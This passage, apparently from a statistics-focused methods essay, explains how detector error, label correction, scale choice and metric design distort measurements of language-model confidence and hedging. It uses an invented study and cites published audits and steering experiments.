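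None of the neutral replies contains such an apology, so the neutral rate stays at 22%. After an objection, 28 of the 82 hedged replies had no hedge other than the apology, so the rate falls from 41% to 27%. With apologies excluded, 25 questions are newly hedged after the objection and 15 are no longer hedged. The increase is 5 points, with an interval from −1 to 11, and McNemar's statistic is 10²/40 = 2.5, below the threshold of 3.84. Apologies account for 14 points of the original 19-point increase.

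The masked version may not be the better detector, which is one reason these numbers alone don't settle the original claim. The researchers wrote the masking rule after seeing the results, and it may also remove real doubt. For example, deleting the sentence "I'm sorry, it may actually be Sydney" removes both the answer and a genuine hedge. The researchers can check this by reading the deleted sentences from the 28 replies that changed and counting how many express doubt about the answer.

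## How detector error creates or hides an effect

When the researchers in the invented study stopped counting apologies as hedging, the measured rise in hedging after an objection shrank from 19 points to 5. If those apologies expressed no doubt about the answer, the detector had created most of the original effect. A detector can also hide or reverse a real effect, and one short equation describes all these cases.

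### The equation for a contrast

Suppose that a detector scores each reply as

$$\text{score}=a+b\times\text{confidence}+g\times\text{condition}+\text{noise}.$$

"Confidence" here means whatever the finding is about, such as the model's own estimate or the doubt in its wording. The condition is 0 for a neutral reply and 1 for a reply after an objection. Averaging the scores in each condition and subtracting gives the contrast

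$$\Delta_D=b\,\delta+g,$$

where δ is the true difference in mean confidence.

The constant *a* adds the same amount to both averages, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A detector that scores every reply 20 points too high can still measure the difference correctly. The noise averages out over many replies and only widens the interval.

The multiplier *b* is how much the score changes when confidence changes by one unit. It is probably small for many of the detectors that Xia and colleagues tested, whose scores barely changed when the answer changed. The term *g* is the artifact, which is how much the score differs between conditions when confidence stays the same. The "may" in an apology contributes to *g*, as would the abstract vocabulary that Chen blames for the link between negativity and certainty in interviews.

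The table shows what five detectors would report if confidence truly fell by 0.10.

| *b* | *g* | Contrast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.10 | correct |
| 0.3 | 0 | −0.03 | shrunk |
| 1 | −0.08 | −0.18 | exaggerated |
| 0.3 | +0.03 | 0 | hidden |
| 0.3 | +0.05 | +0.02 | reversed |

A contrast of −0.08 could be a real fall of 0.08, a real fall of 0.16 that the detector halved, or pure artifact, and we can't tell which from the contrast alone. Scoring more replies doesn't help, because the interval shrinks around *b*δ + *g* rather than around the real change δ.

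### Detectors that answer yes or no

A detector that labels replies as hedged or not hedged can make two kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of truly hedged replies that it flags. Its specificity is the share of unhedged replies that it leaves alone. If the true hedging rate is θ, the observed rate is

$$p=\text{sensitivity}\times\theta+(1-\text{specificity})(1-\theta),$$

which rearranges to

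$$p=(1-\text{specificity})+J\theta,\qquad J=\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1.$$

So *a* is the false-positive rate and *b* is *J*, known as Youden's index. *J* is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags hedged and unhedged replies equally often. If the error rates are the same in both conditions and *J* is positive, errors can shrink a difference but can't create one.

If a detector has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9 in both conditions, true rates of 30% and 50% will appear as 31% and 45%, so a rise of 20 points will look like a rise of 14.

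The first of these observed rates is almost right only because the detector's two errors nearly cancel. It misses 6 points of real hedging and adds 7 points of false hedging. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the true hedging rate at which the errors cancel exactly, which is one third for this detector. A researcher who checked only that the overall rate matched human labels in the neutral condition could therefore miss a serious problem with the detector.

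Overall accuracy can mislead too. If only 10% of replies are hedged, a word list that never flags anything is 90% accurate, although its *J* is 0. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives the same warning about judges that accept most answers as correct.

Now suppose that the true hedging rate is 30% in both conditions and the sensitivity is still 0.8, but the specificity is 0.95 for neutral replies and 0.85 after an objection. The observed rates are

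$$0.8\times0.3+0.05\times0.7=27.5\%\quad\text{and}\quad0.8\times0.3+0.15\times0.7=34.5\%.$$

The detected rate rises by 7 points when the true rate does not rise. This is differential error, meaning that the detector's error rate differs between the conditions. A word list used to count apologies has this problem because most of its false positives come after an objection.

Differential error can also hide a real effect. If the two specificities are swapped and hedging truly rises from 30% to 40%, the observed rates are 34.5% and 35%.

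### Recovering the true rates

When researchers know a detector's error rates, they can solve the equation for θ:

$$\theta=\frac{p+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for LLM judges. The error rates normally come from a calibration set, a sample of replies that people have labelled. The table shows the correction applied to the false rise of 7 points.

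| | Neutral | After objection | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Observed rate | 27.5% | 34.5% | 7 points |
| Corrected with each condition's own error rates | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 25% | 35% | 10 points |

With separate error rates, the correction works perfectly. With an average specificity of 0.9 for both conditions, it makes the artifact worse. The shared correction divides the whole contrast by *b*, which gives

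$$\frac{b\,\delta+g}{b}=\delta+\frac{g}{b}.$$

This restores the true difference to its full size but also enlarges the artifact, here from 7 points to 7/0.7 = 10.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe example of this problem with a real judge. The study compares two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, rather than two conditions. Mistral Large judged their answers to biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, and its *J* was 0.382 for Qwen's answers but only 0.094 for Gemma's.

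| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.048 | – |
| Raw judgements | −0.127 | −0.173 to −0.079 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −0.330 | −0.493 to −0.194 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.002 | −0.635 to +0.528 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +0.149 | +0.059 to +0.237 |

The raw judgements rank the wrong model first, and the shared correction makes that error 2.6 times as large. Correcting each model with its own error rates removes the false certainty, but the result is useless because dividing by 0.094 multiplies any noise in Gemma's estimate by more than ten. PPI++, a method covered below, ranks the models correctly but overestimates the difference between them.

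Fiedler recommends reporting *J* for each group, along with the difference and its interval. An interval that excludes 0 is a strong warning against using shared error rates, but they can still mislead when the interval includes 0. For Mistral Large on mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in *J* ran from −0.253 to 0.016. The true difference in accuracy was 0.003, but correcting with shared error rates gave −0.089, with an interval that excluded 0.

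Detector error can create an apparent difference between two conditions even when *J* is the same in both. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are 0.70 and 0.95 in one condition and 0.80 and 0.85 in the other. *J* is 0.65 in both, but a true rate of 30% appears as 24.5% in the first and 34.5% in the second. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately across conditions is therefore better than comparing *J*.

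### Correcting a contrast with hand labels

Another approach skips the error rates and estimates the error in the contrast directly. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine cheap scores for many items with trusted labels for a few. For a contrast, each item is a question. Let *f* be the change in the detector's score between the two conditions and *Y* the change according to human labels. The estimate is

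$$\hat\delta=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}f_i}_{\text{detector's contrast}}-\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_{\text{labelled}}(f_i-Y_i)}_{\text{average error}}.$$

The second term, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier, estimates (*b* − 1)δ + *g*. Subtracting it from the contrast leaves δ, so researchers don't need to know *b* or *g*. The method works even if the error differs between conditions, as long as researchers choose the labelled questions at random and label both replies to each.

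Suppose the researchers in the invented study choose 50 of their 200 questions and have people label the 100 replies without knowing which came before the objection and which came after. The word list flags 10 more replies as hedged after the objection than before, but the labellers flag only 3 more. The list therefore overstates the rise by 7 replies over 50 questions, or 14 percentage points. On the other 150 questions, the list flags 28 more replies after the objection, a rise of 18.7 points. Subtracting the 14-point error gives a corrected rise of 4.7 points.

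The 95% interval is

$$\hat\delta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}.$$

If the word list is wrong on 7 of the 50 labelled questions, each time by counting a hedge that isn't there after the objection, σ for *f* − *Y* is 0.35. For *f*, σ is 0.52, based on the earlier table of 50 newly hedged and 12 no longer hedged questions. These values give a margin of about 13 points. If the labellers found that 7 questions gained a hedge and 4 lost one, their labels alone would also give a margin of about 13 points, so adding the word list would not noticeably narrow it.

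The method *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the detector a weight, λ. As Fiedler writes it, the estimate is

$$\hat\delta=\bar Y_{\text{labelled}}+\lambda\,(\bar f_{\text{unlabelled}}-\bar f_{\text{labelled}}).$$

A λ of 1 gives the original method, and a λ of 0 uses only the labels. PPI++ sets λ to the value that makes the estimate most precise, so a poor detector gets little weight. In the example, λ is about 0.5 and the margin falls to about 10 points.

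That margin is still too wide to show whether hedging rose at all. But the same labels are enough to show that the word list overstates the change, because its average error is 14 points, plus or minus about 10. Detecting a large measurement error can take far fewer labels than measuring the small effect that may remain once it is corrected.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, propose a closely related method, design-based supervised learning. It lets researchers label some replies more often than others, provided that they set each reply's chance of selection themselves and never set it to zero. Each reply gets an adjusted score,

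$$\tilde Y=\hat g+\frac{R}{\pi}(Y-\hat g),$$

where *ĝ* is a prediction of the human label, *R* is 1 if someone labelled the reply and 0 otherwise, and π is the chance of selection. The researchers train the prediction on labelled replies from other parts of the data, then compare the mean adjusted scores of the two conditions.

Suppose researchers label half of the replies that contain an apology and a tenth of the rest. Two replies say "I may have been unclear", and the detector predicts 1 for both, although neither answer contains a hedge. On average, the researchers label one of the two. Its adjusted score is 1 + (0 − 1)/0.5 = −1, while the other reply keeps its score of 1. The mean is 0, which is correct. Researchers can therefore use most of their labels on replies where they expect the detector to fail.

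Egami and colleagues used 18 datasets to test a method that corrects a model's labels with a smaller set of human labels. In one dataset, a language model labelled 500 texts for misinformation with 77.6% accuracy. Estimates of the share of misinformation from the raw labels were off by 9 percentage points, and their 95% intervals contained the true share only 0.6% of the time. With 100 human labels, the corrected estimate had almost no bias, and its intervals contained the true share 96.2% of the time. Its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the human labels alone. On a hate-speech dataset where the model was only 35.9% accurate, the typical error was 3.6 points with the correction and 3.7 with the human labels alone. The correction removed the bias in both cases, but it didn't save much human labelling when the model was less accurate.

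### How many labels are enough

For prediction-powered inference with a very large unlabelled set, a margin of *h* requires roughly

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma_{f-Y}}{h}\right)^2$$

labelled questions. With a σ of 0.35 and a target of 5 points, that is about 190 questions, or 380 replies. The invented study has only 400 replies, all short, so the researchers might as well label every one. Even then, the margin would be about 6 points, and narrowing it further would take more questions. Correction from a subsample makes more sense for something like Young's 10,276 reasoning traces.

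Extra judge calls can't replace labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* points out that they reduce the uncertainty in the judge's average but not the uncertainty about the judge's errors.

Correcting with sensitivity and specificity can require even more labels. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 0.1 wide. Their judge has a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and a raw rate of 0.3, which implies a true rate of 0, so the interval is cut off at 0 and loses its lower half. With a raw rate of 0.5, their formula gives a width of about 0.21. The difference between two such conditions, each with its own 200 labels, would have an interval about 0.30 wide.

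Human labels alone would do better here than the correction. Lee and colleagues work out when their correction beats averaging the same number of human labels, assuming unlimited free judgements from the model. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, even in the most favourable case, a true rate of 50%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes between pairs of answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more efficient than this correction for yes-or-no judgements.

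Lee and colleagues show that the older correction, unlike prediction-powered inference, stays unbiased when the labelled replies contain a different share of positives from the rest. But this holds only if the detector's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets. If the objection changes the detector's errors, neither method can correct the objection condition using only labels from neutral replies.

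All of these methods assume the human labels are correct. If labellers also mistake "I may have been unclear" for doubt about the answer, the correction won't remove the artifact. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) extends the method of Egami and colleagues by having someone review a random subset of the labels. This can help when the property is visible in the text, such as whether an answer contains a hedge. But nobody can hand-label the model's own estimate, so no labelled subsample can correct a measured difference in that estimate.

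### Cutoffs, ceilings and scale

The equation for a contrast also assumes that *b* is the same at every level of confidence. A cutoff breaks this assumption, because a change in the score counts only if it crosses the cutoff. Suppose stated confidence ranges evenly from 76 to 100 in one condition and from 68 to 92 in the other, so the means differ by 8 points. If a researcher counts replies above 50, the share is 100% in both conditions and the difference disappears. With a cutoff of 84, 67% of replies count in the first condition and 33% in the second.

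A ceiling on the confidence scale can also hide an effect. A model that already states 99% confidence on easy questions has almost no room to go higher. If a user's encouragement raises its stated confidence only on hard questions, the encouragement may still have affected its confidence on easy questions too.

The choice of scale matters most for findings that compare two differences. Suppose an objection lowers the probability of the model's original answer from 0.90 to 0.60 on easy questions and from 0.60 to 0.40 on hard ones. The probability falls by 0.30 on easy questions and 0.20 on hard ones, so easy questions seem more affected. On a log scale, both changes are ln(2/3), or about −0.41, so easy and hard questions seem equally affected.

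Statisticians call a difference between differences an interaction. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, argued that psychologists can't interpret many interactions in response probabilities without specifying how those probabilities relate to the mental quantity of interest. *To transform or not to transform* gives an example in which a related word cuts younger adults' reaction times from 700 to 600 milliseconds and older adults' from 910 to 780. The reduction is 30 milliseconds larger for the older group, but proportionally the same for both.

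Rescaling can reverse a comparison. A fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.90 is smaller than a fall from 0.60 to 0.50, but it is larger in log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), at 0.75 compared with 0.41.

Some interactions remain under any order-preserving change of scale. If an objection lowers confidence on hard questions and raises it on easy ones, changing the scale this way can't make the two effects equal, because it can't change the direction of either. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* makes the same point about genes whose effect changes direction with the environment. This is guaranteed for single values but not for averages over many answers. The four scores in the first section showed that two detectors can rank every answer identically and still give different conditions the higher mean.

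AUROC avoids the problem because it depends only on the order of the scores, so it is the same for probabilities, logarithms or log-odds. A researcher could use it to compare how well confidence separates right from wrong answers within each condition. If the artifact adds the same *g* to every reply after an objection, these AUROCs don't change either. But AUROC doesn't measure how high confidence is, so confidence could fall by 30 points on every answer without changing it.

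Cutoffs can still change AUROC, because they turn different scores into ties. In the earlier table of five answers, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.83 and the token score had 1. If a researcher replaces each score with "above 0.5" or "below 0.5", both AUROCs drop to 0.75, which hides the difference between the detectors.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

The best-known argument about whether a metric created a finding about language models concerns capability, not confidence. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. As models grew, performance on some tasks stayed near chance and then rose sharply, so nobody could predict the rise from the smaller models.

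In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the choice of metric might create these jumps. When they kept the models' outputs fixed and replaced all-or-nothing metrics with continuous ones, sharp jumps in accuracy became smooth curves, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

Suppose an answer has ten tokens, the metric requires all ten to be right, and each token has the same chance of being right, independently of the others.

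| Chance that each token is right | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the whole answer is right | 0.001 | 0.006 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Steady improvement on single tokens can look like no progress followed by a sudden jump when a score requires every token to be right. Similarly, the apparent size of a change in confidence can depend on how token probabilities are combined. If an objection lowers the probability of each token in a ten-token answer from 0.95 to 0.90, the length-normalised likelihood also falls from 0.95 to 0.90, but the sequence likelihood falls from 0.60 to 0.35.

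Later studies found jumps that this can't explain. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. They compared performance with pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text. All three models stayed at chance on two sets of exam questions and two of maths problems until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved gradually.

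Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct answer showed the same turning point. The Brier score, a squared error in the predicted probabilities, had already started to improve before that point, which might seem to support the mirage argument. But a model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 gets a Brier score of

$$(1-0.25)^2+3\times0.25^2=0.75,$$

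and the models did no better than this until the loss reached the threshold. The early improvement therefore didn't show that they had learned any answers. They might only have become better at spreading their probabilities evenly. A smooth curve from a continuous metric can mislead as well.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation for some jumps. They trained many copies of a small model at each of several sizes, changing only the random seed between copies of the same size, and tested whether each copy could add longer numbers than it had seen in training. At many sizes, the copies split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. The share of successful copies grew gradually with size. A researcher who trains only one model per size can therefore see a sudden jump when the next model is in the successful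 group. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous loss measure.

They found a similar split in a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset its last layer in 80 different ways and retrained each version on news text mixed with exam questions. With 10% exam questions, one group of versions scored near 0% and the other scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing, mostly because the first group hadn't learned the answer format. The loss also fell into separate groups. These models were small and only partly retrained, so the result may not explain the jumps in much larger ones.

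Metric choice still seems to explain a large share of the original jumps. Zhao and colleagues cite Schaeffer and colleagues' figure that 8% of the datasets with the most pronounced jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, remained emergent. But a continuous metric doesn't always make a jump disappear. When only 5% of the training data were exam questions, nearly all versions of the small model had an accuracy close to 0, and groups were visible in the loss that were not visible in the accuracy.

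## What it means when measures disagree

In the invented study, stated confidence fell by 8 points after an objection, while the token score rose by 0.03. One of these measures may be faulty. Both may be noisy, and the disagreement mostly chance. Or both may work but measure different properties, so the model might assign its answer a higher probability but be less likely to endorse it. These explanations lead to different predictions, so researchers can test them against each other.

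A faulty detector makes systematic errors, like the word list that counted apologies as hedges. Running the detector again usually won't expose these errors because they repeat, but checking its scores against labels can. Fixing the fault should then bring the measures closer together.

A noisy measure gives different scores when nothing relevant has changed. Its reliability is the correlation between two repeats of the same measurement, and low reliability limits how well it can correlate with anything else. If two properties correlate at ρ and the measures of them have reliabilities *R*₁ and *R*₂, a standard result in psychometrics puts the observed correlation at about

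$$r=\rho\sqrt{R_1R_2}.$$

Two measures of exactly the same property, with reliabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, would therefore correlate at only 0.45.

If the measures track different properties, both can be reliable, and some interventions should change one without changing the other. Young's classifiers are probably an example, since one counted any mention of a hint and the other counted a mention only if the hint served as a reason.

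| Reading | Repeat the measurement | Check against labels | Intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector is faulty | Both can give stable scores | One fails at its own task | Repairing the fault removes the disagreement |
| Both are noisy | Scores change between repeats | Both do poorly, and averaging repeats helps | Changes differ from one run to the next |
| They measure different properties | Both give stable scores | Each predicts a different outcome best | One measure moves and the other doesn't |

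Researchers can repeat a measurement by running the same prompt again or by rewording it without changing its meaning. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends both, even at a temperature of 0. In the invented study, both 95% intervals exclude 0, so the opposite signs are unlikely to be due to luck in the choice of questions. But the researchers used only one wording of the confidence request, and the intervals don't account for how another wording might have changed the results. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), switching between equivalent prompts changed stated confidence enough to alter decisions based on a cutoff.

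When researchers check a measure against labels, the labels also have to fit the property being measured. Most studies use correctness as the label, which favours detectors trained to predict it. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, probes had an AUROC 0.09 to 0.15 higher than stated confidence on factual recall and logical reasoning. But the probes had been trained on labelled answers, while the stated confidence came directly from the models, without that training.

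*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a clearer case of a faulty measure. Seven instruction-tuned models each answered 524 trivia questions and stated their confidence as a number. None of the models' numbers met the criteria Cacioli had set in advance for validly separating right answers from wrong ones. Asking for labels instead of numbers didn't help, and token probabilities explained less than 1% of the variation in stated confidence. Because stated confidence hardly varied, it would disagree with almost any measure that did.

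The problem may be the format, though, rather than the model. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) compares stated confidence with a test in which models keep or withdraw their answers. Gemma 3 12B passed a validity check on the keep-or-withdraw test, but its stated confidence on MMLU had an AUROC of 0.505, which is practically chance. The questions differed as well as the format, so it's unclear which explains the different results.

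### An audit of three measures

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared stated confidence, probes and sample agreement in five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 questions from each of six question sets, three factual and three maths. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and pass marks before running the tests.

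The researchers asked for confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. In the choice format, a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong answer −2 and a pass 0. If the formats measured one stable quantity, their scores should rank the answers similarly, so the researchers required a Spearman correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats.

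| Formats compared | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Number and label | 0.126 |
| Number and choice | −0.069 |
| Label and choice | 0.247 |

A yes-or-no choice can't correlate perfectly with a score that has many values. If a quarter of the choices were passes, the highest possible correlation with a score with no ties would be 0.75, so 0.60 was a high target. The results were still far below 0.60.

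The models also stated a confidence of 90% or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 replies. Under the scoring rule, answering scores better on average than passing when the chance of being right is above 2/3, so a model that acted on a stated 90% would never pass. The models passed on 26.8% of these questions.

Xia and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. When they tried seven versions of the confidence request, stated confidence scored 0.913 on their measure of stability, slightly below the 0.986 it scored when they varied the prompt for the answer. Both results could be right. If nearly all scores lie between 90 and 100, a new format can change their order substantially while barely changing their values.

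The low correlations don't show whether the formats measure different properties or are just noisy. A correlation of 0.126 could come from perfectly reliable measures of two almost unrelated properties, or from two measures of the same property that each have a reliability of 0.126. Correlating each format's results with those from a slightly reworded version would distinguish these cases.

Ghosh and colleagues also compared stated confidence with sample agreement on each question, after calibrating the scores to match how often the answers were right. They counted scores above 0.5 as high. Of 831 questions, 90 had low stated confidence and high agreement, and only 9 had the reverse, as if the models understated their confidence ten times as often as they overstated it.

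The cutoff produced most of this pattern. The questions came from nine combinations of a model and a question set, and in eight of them calibrated stated confidence never rose above 0.5. High stated confidence with low agreement was therefore impossible there. All 90 cases came from two combinations, and all 9 came from one. Without the cutoff, stated confidence minus sample agreement averaged −0.006, so neither measure was generally higher. (Calibration pulls averages towards a model's accuracy, so some of this balance is probably built in.)

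The probes read the hidden state at the end of the question and predicted whether ten sampled answers would disagree more than usual. On factual questions, a probe usually succeeded within the first 5% of the network's layers. This may not mean that a model recognises its own uncertainty almost at once, because a classifier that only counted the words in the question, giving rare words more weight, did at least as well as the early probe in 9 of 11 combinations. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on questions about popular subjects, the word-count classifier had an AUROC of 0.882 and the probe had 0.864.

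The early probes may therefore be recognising kinds of question. At its best layer, the probe still beat the word counts in all 11 combinations, by 0.04 to 0.13, although picking the best of 21 layers inflates these margins.

Even with correctness as the label, the choice of statistic changed which measure looked best. The Brier score splits into three parts:

$$\text{Brier}=\text{reliability error}-\text{resolution}+\text{uncertainty}.$$

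Reliability error is a squared version of what ECE measures. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. Resolution is how far accuracy varies between bins of confidence:

$$\text{resolution}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,(\mathrm{accuracy}_b-\mathrm{accuracy})^2.$$

The table gives the results for the 842 questions that have all three measures. Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score, and higher is better for resolution.

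| Measure | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sample agreement | 0.068 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence has the lowest ECE because, after calibration, it stays close to the models' average accuracy of 28%. Sample agreement has twice the resolution and the best Brier score. But *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* found that sample agreement was a poor substitute for stated confidence in two models, because repeated answers often contained the same error.

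The audit covers one family of small models. Of its five hypotheses, two failed outright, one had partial support and one had no support. The researchers couldn't test the fifth, which compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version, because the base model almost exclusively used two of the five labels.

### Predicting correctness or predicting a decision

A model's stated confidence can predict correctness poorly and still be a good measure of something else, such as whether the model will later commit to an answer or abstain. Kumaran tested eight models and found that their confidence ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness. The models included GPT-4o and a Qwen 3 model with 235 billion parameters, so the evidence isn't limited to small models.

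That difference alone doesn't show that stated confidence contains anything besides an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model rates four answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and abstains whenever its rating is below 0.7. The ratings predict whether it abstains perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, no matter how well they predict correctness. A rating will usually predict a decision that depends on it better than it predicts whether the answer is correct.

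Kumaran therefore removed what stated confidence shared with token probabilities, which were the better predictor of correctness in the four models that don't reason before answering. The method fits a line that predicts each rating from the token score and keeps the remainder:

$$\text{remainder}=\text{rating}-(\alpha+\beta\times\text{token score}).$$

What remained of the rating after removing the token score predicted abstention in all eight combinations of model and dataset. Kumaran argues that this remainder would predict neither outcome if the rating held only information about correctness plus random noise. The table gives median AUROCs for this calculation and the reverse, which removes the rating from the token score.

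| Remainder | Predicting the decision | Predicting correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, without the token score | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Token score, without stated confidence | 0.63 | 0.69 |

This is good evidence that the two measures aren't interchangeable. Part of the model's stated confidence predicts its later choice but has no consistent relation to whether it is right.

The remainder's link to commitment is weaker evidence of a separate readiness to commit. Kumaran's prediction for the remainder holds if the noise enters only when the model writes its rating. If the error is already in the model's estimate, it will affect both the rating and the choice. For example, if a model overestimates its ability to answer questions about opera, it will rate its opera answers highly and commit to them. The remainder will then predict commitment but not correctness, even though the model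 has only one estimate. Kumaran accepts that an estimate can be inaccurate and still count as confidence.

In models that reason before answering, stated confidence also predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, by a median AUROC of 0.16. Removing the token score is less informative for these models, because the probability of the final answer reflects little of the uncertainty in a long chain of reasoning. Stated confidence predicted correctness better than the token score did in four of the seven combinations with both measures.

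### How models compute and use stated confidence

Correlations can't show where a rating comes from, so *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* altered hidden states directly. It took the state just after an answer that Gemma 3 27B had rated low and inserted it just after an answer that the model had rated high. The high rating fell, and the reverse swap raised the low rating, although the question and answer stayed the same in each case. The model forms this state before it reads the request for a rating. Token probabilities explained about 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the state just after the answer explained 38% at one layer. The confidence signal was in the same place in Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, though disrupting that position alone had little effect in Magistral.

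Models also seem to act on signals of this kind. Kumaran and colleagues built a direction in Gemma 3 27B's hidden states from the difference between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, then added it to the states while the model answered new questions, a technique called activation steering. The model abstained 66.5% of the time when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time when steered most strongly towards high confidence.

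The size of this effect is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. Pushing the model along the high-confidence direction should therefore make abstention less likely, whatever else that direction represents.

Stated confidence and token scores correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4 in the four models tested, and each helped predict abstention even after accounting for the other. Yet in Gemma 3 27B, researchers could predict both measures from a single hidden state just before the answer. Kumaran and colleagues describe the two measures as incomplete readouts of one richer internal state, which would mean that each draws on partly different information in that state.

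To separate stated confidence from token scores in Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran took the direction for stated confidence and removed its overlap with the direction for token scores. Steering the model along the remaining direction still changed how often it abstained. The two directions overlapped too much in Gemma 3 27B to run the same test, so the causal result comes from one model.

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, steered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When Llama-3.1-8B rated its chances of solving maths problems without attempting them, steering moved its mean stated confidence from 18% to 86%. When models solved a problem and rated it in the same reply, stronger steering lowered their accuracy as well as changing their stated confidence.

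Miao and Ungar also found that the weights of a probe for accuracy and a probe for stated confidence were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. They take this as a sign that a model represents the two separately. But perpendicular weights don't guarantee unrelated scores. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the scores have covariance

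$$w_1^{\top}\Sigma\,w_2,$$

which can be large even when *w*₁ and *w*₂ are perpendicular. Suppose the hidden state has two numbers that always rise and fall together. A probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second have perpendicular weights and perfectly correlated scores.

Some of what moves stated confidence looks more like bias in the measure. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) studied two models with 3 billion parameters and found a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, that raised confidence ratings on wrong answers. Steering these components lowered Qwen2.5-3B's ECE on PopQA from 0.492 to 0.111. In a check on Qwen2.5-7B, ECE fell from 0.647 to 0.068. These drops show that a measure can have a large bias of its own that researchers can reduce, though ECE doesn't measure whether the adjusted ratings are any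 better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Four measures of the same dialogues

*Not One Belief*, by Duc-Vinh Tran, is closest to the invented study because it measures confidence before and after a user's follow-up. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions. After each first answer, the user asked the model to answer again, agreed with it, challenged it with a wrong answer, or challenged it with the correct one. Tran measured stated confidence, length-normalised likelihood, P(True) and the score of a probe trained only on first answers. The table gives the average change in each measure from the first answer to the second.

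| User's follow-up | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.007 |
| Agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.002 |
| Challenges with a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.258 |
| Challenges with the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | −0.003 |

In every row, at least one measure rises and another falls. A researcher who used stated confidence would report that agreeing with the model makes it less confident, and one who used likelihood would report the opposite.

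Measures of calibration disagree in the same way. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.497 to 0.375, while the ECE of likelihood rose from 0.230 to 0.411. The lower ECE for stated confidence is not a real improvement, because the average was about 0.3 below accuracy both before and after the suggestion. The model's average stated confidence was 0.28 on its first answers, whereas models from the same family mostly stated 90 or more out of 100 in the audit by Ghosh and colleagues. The audit used different questions and prompts, but a gap that large shows that a stated number means little without the prompt that produced it.

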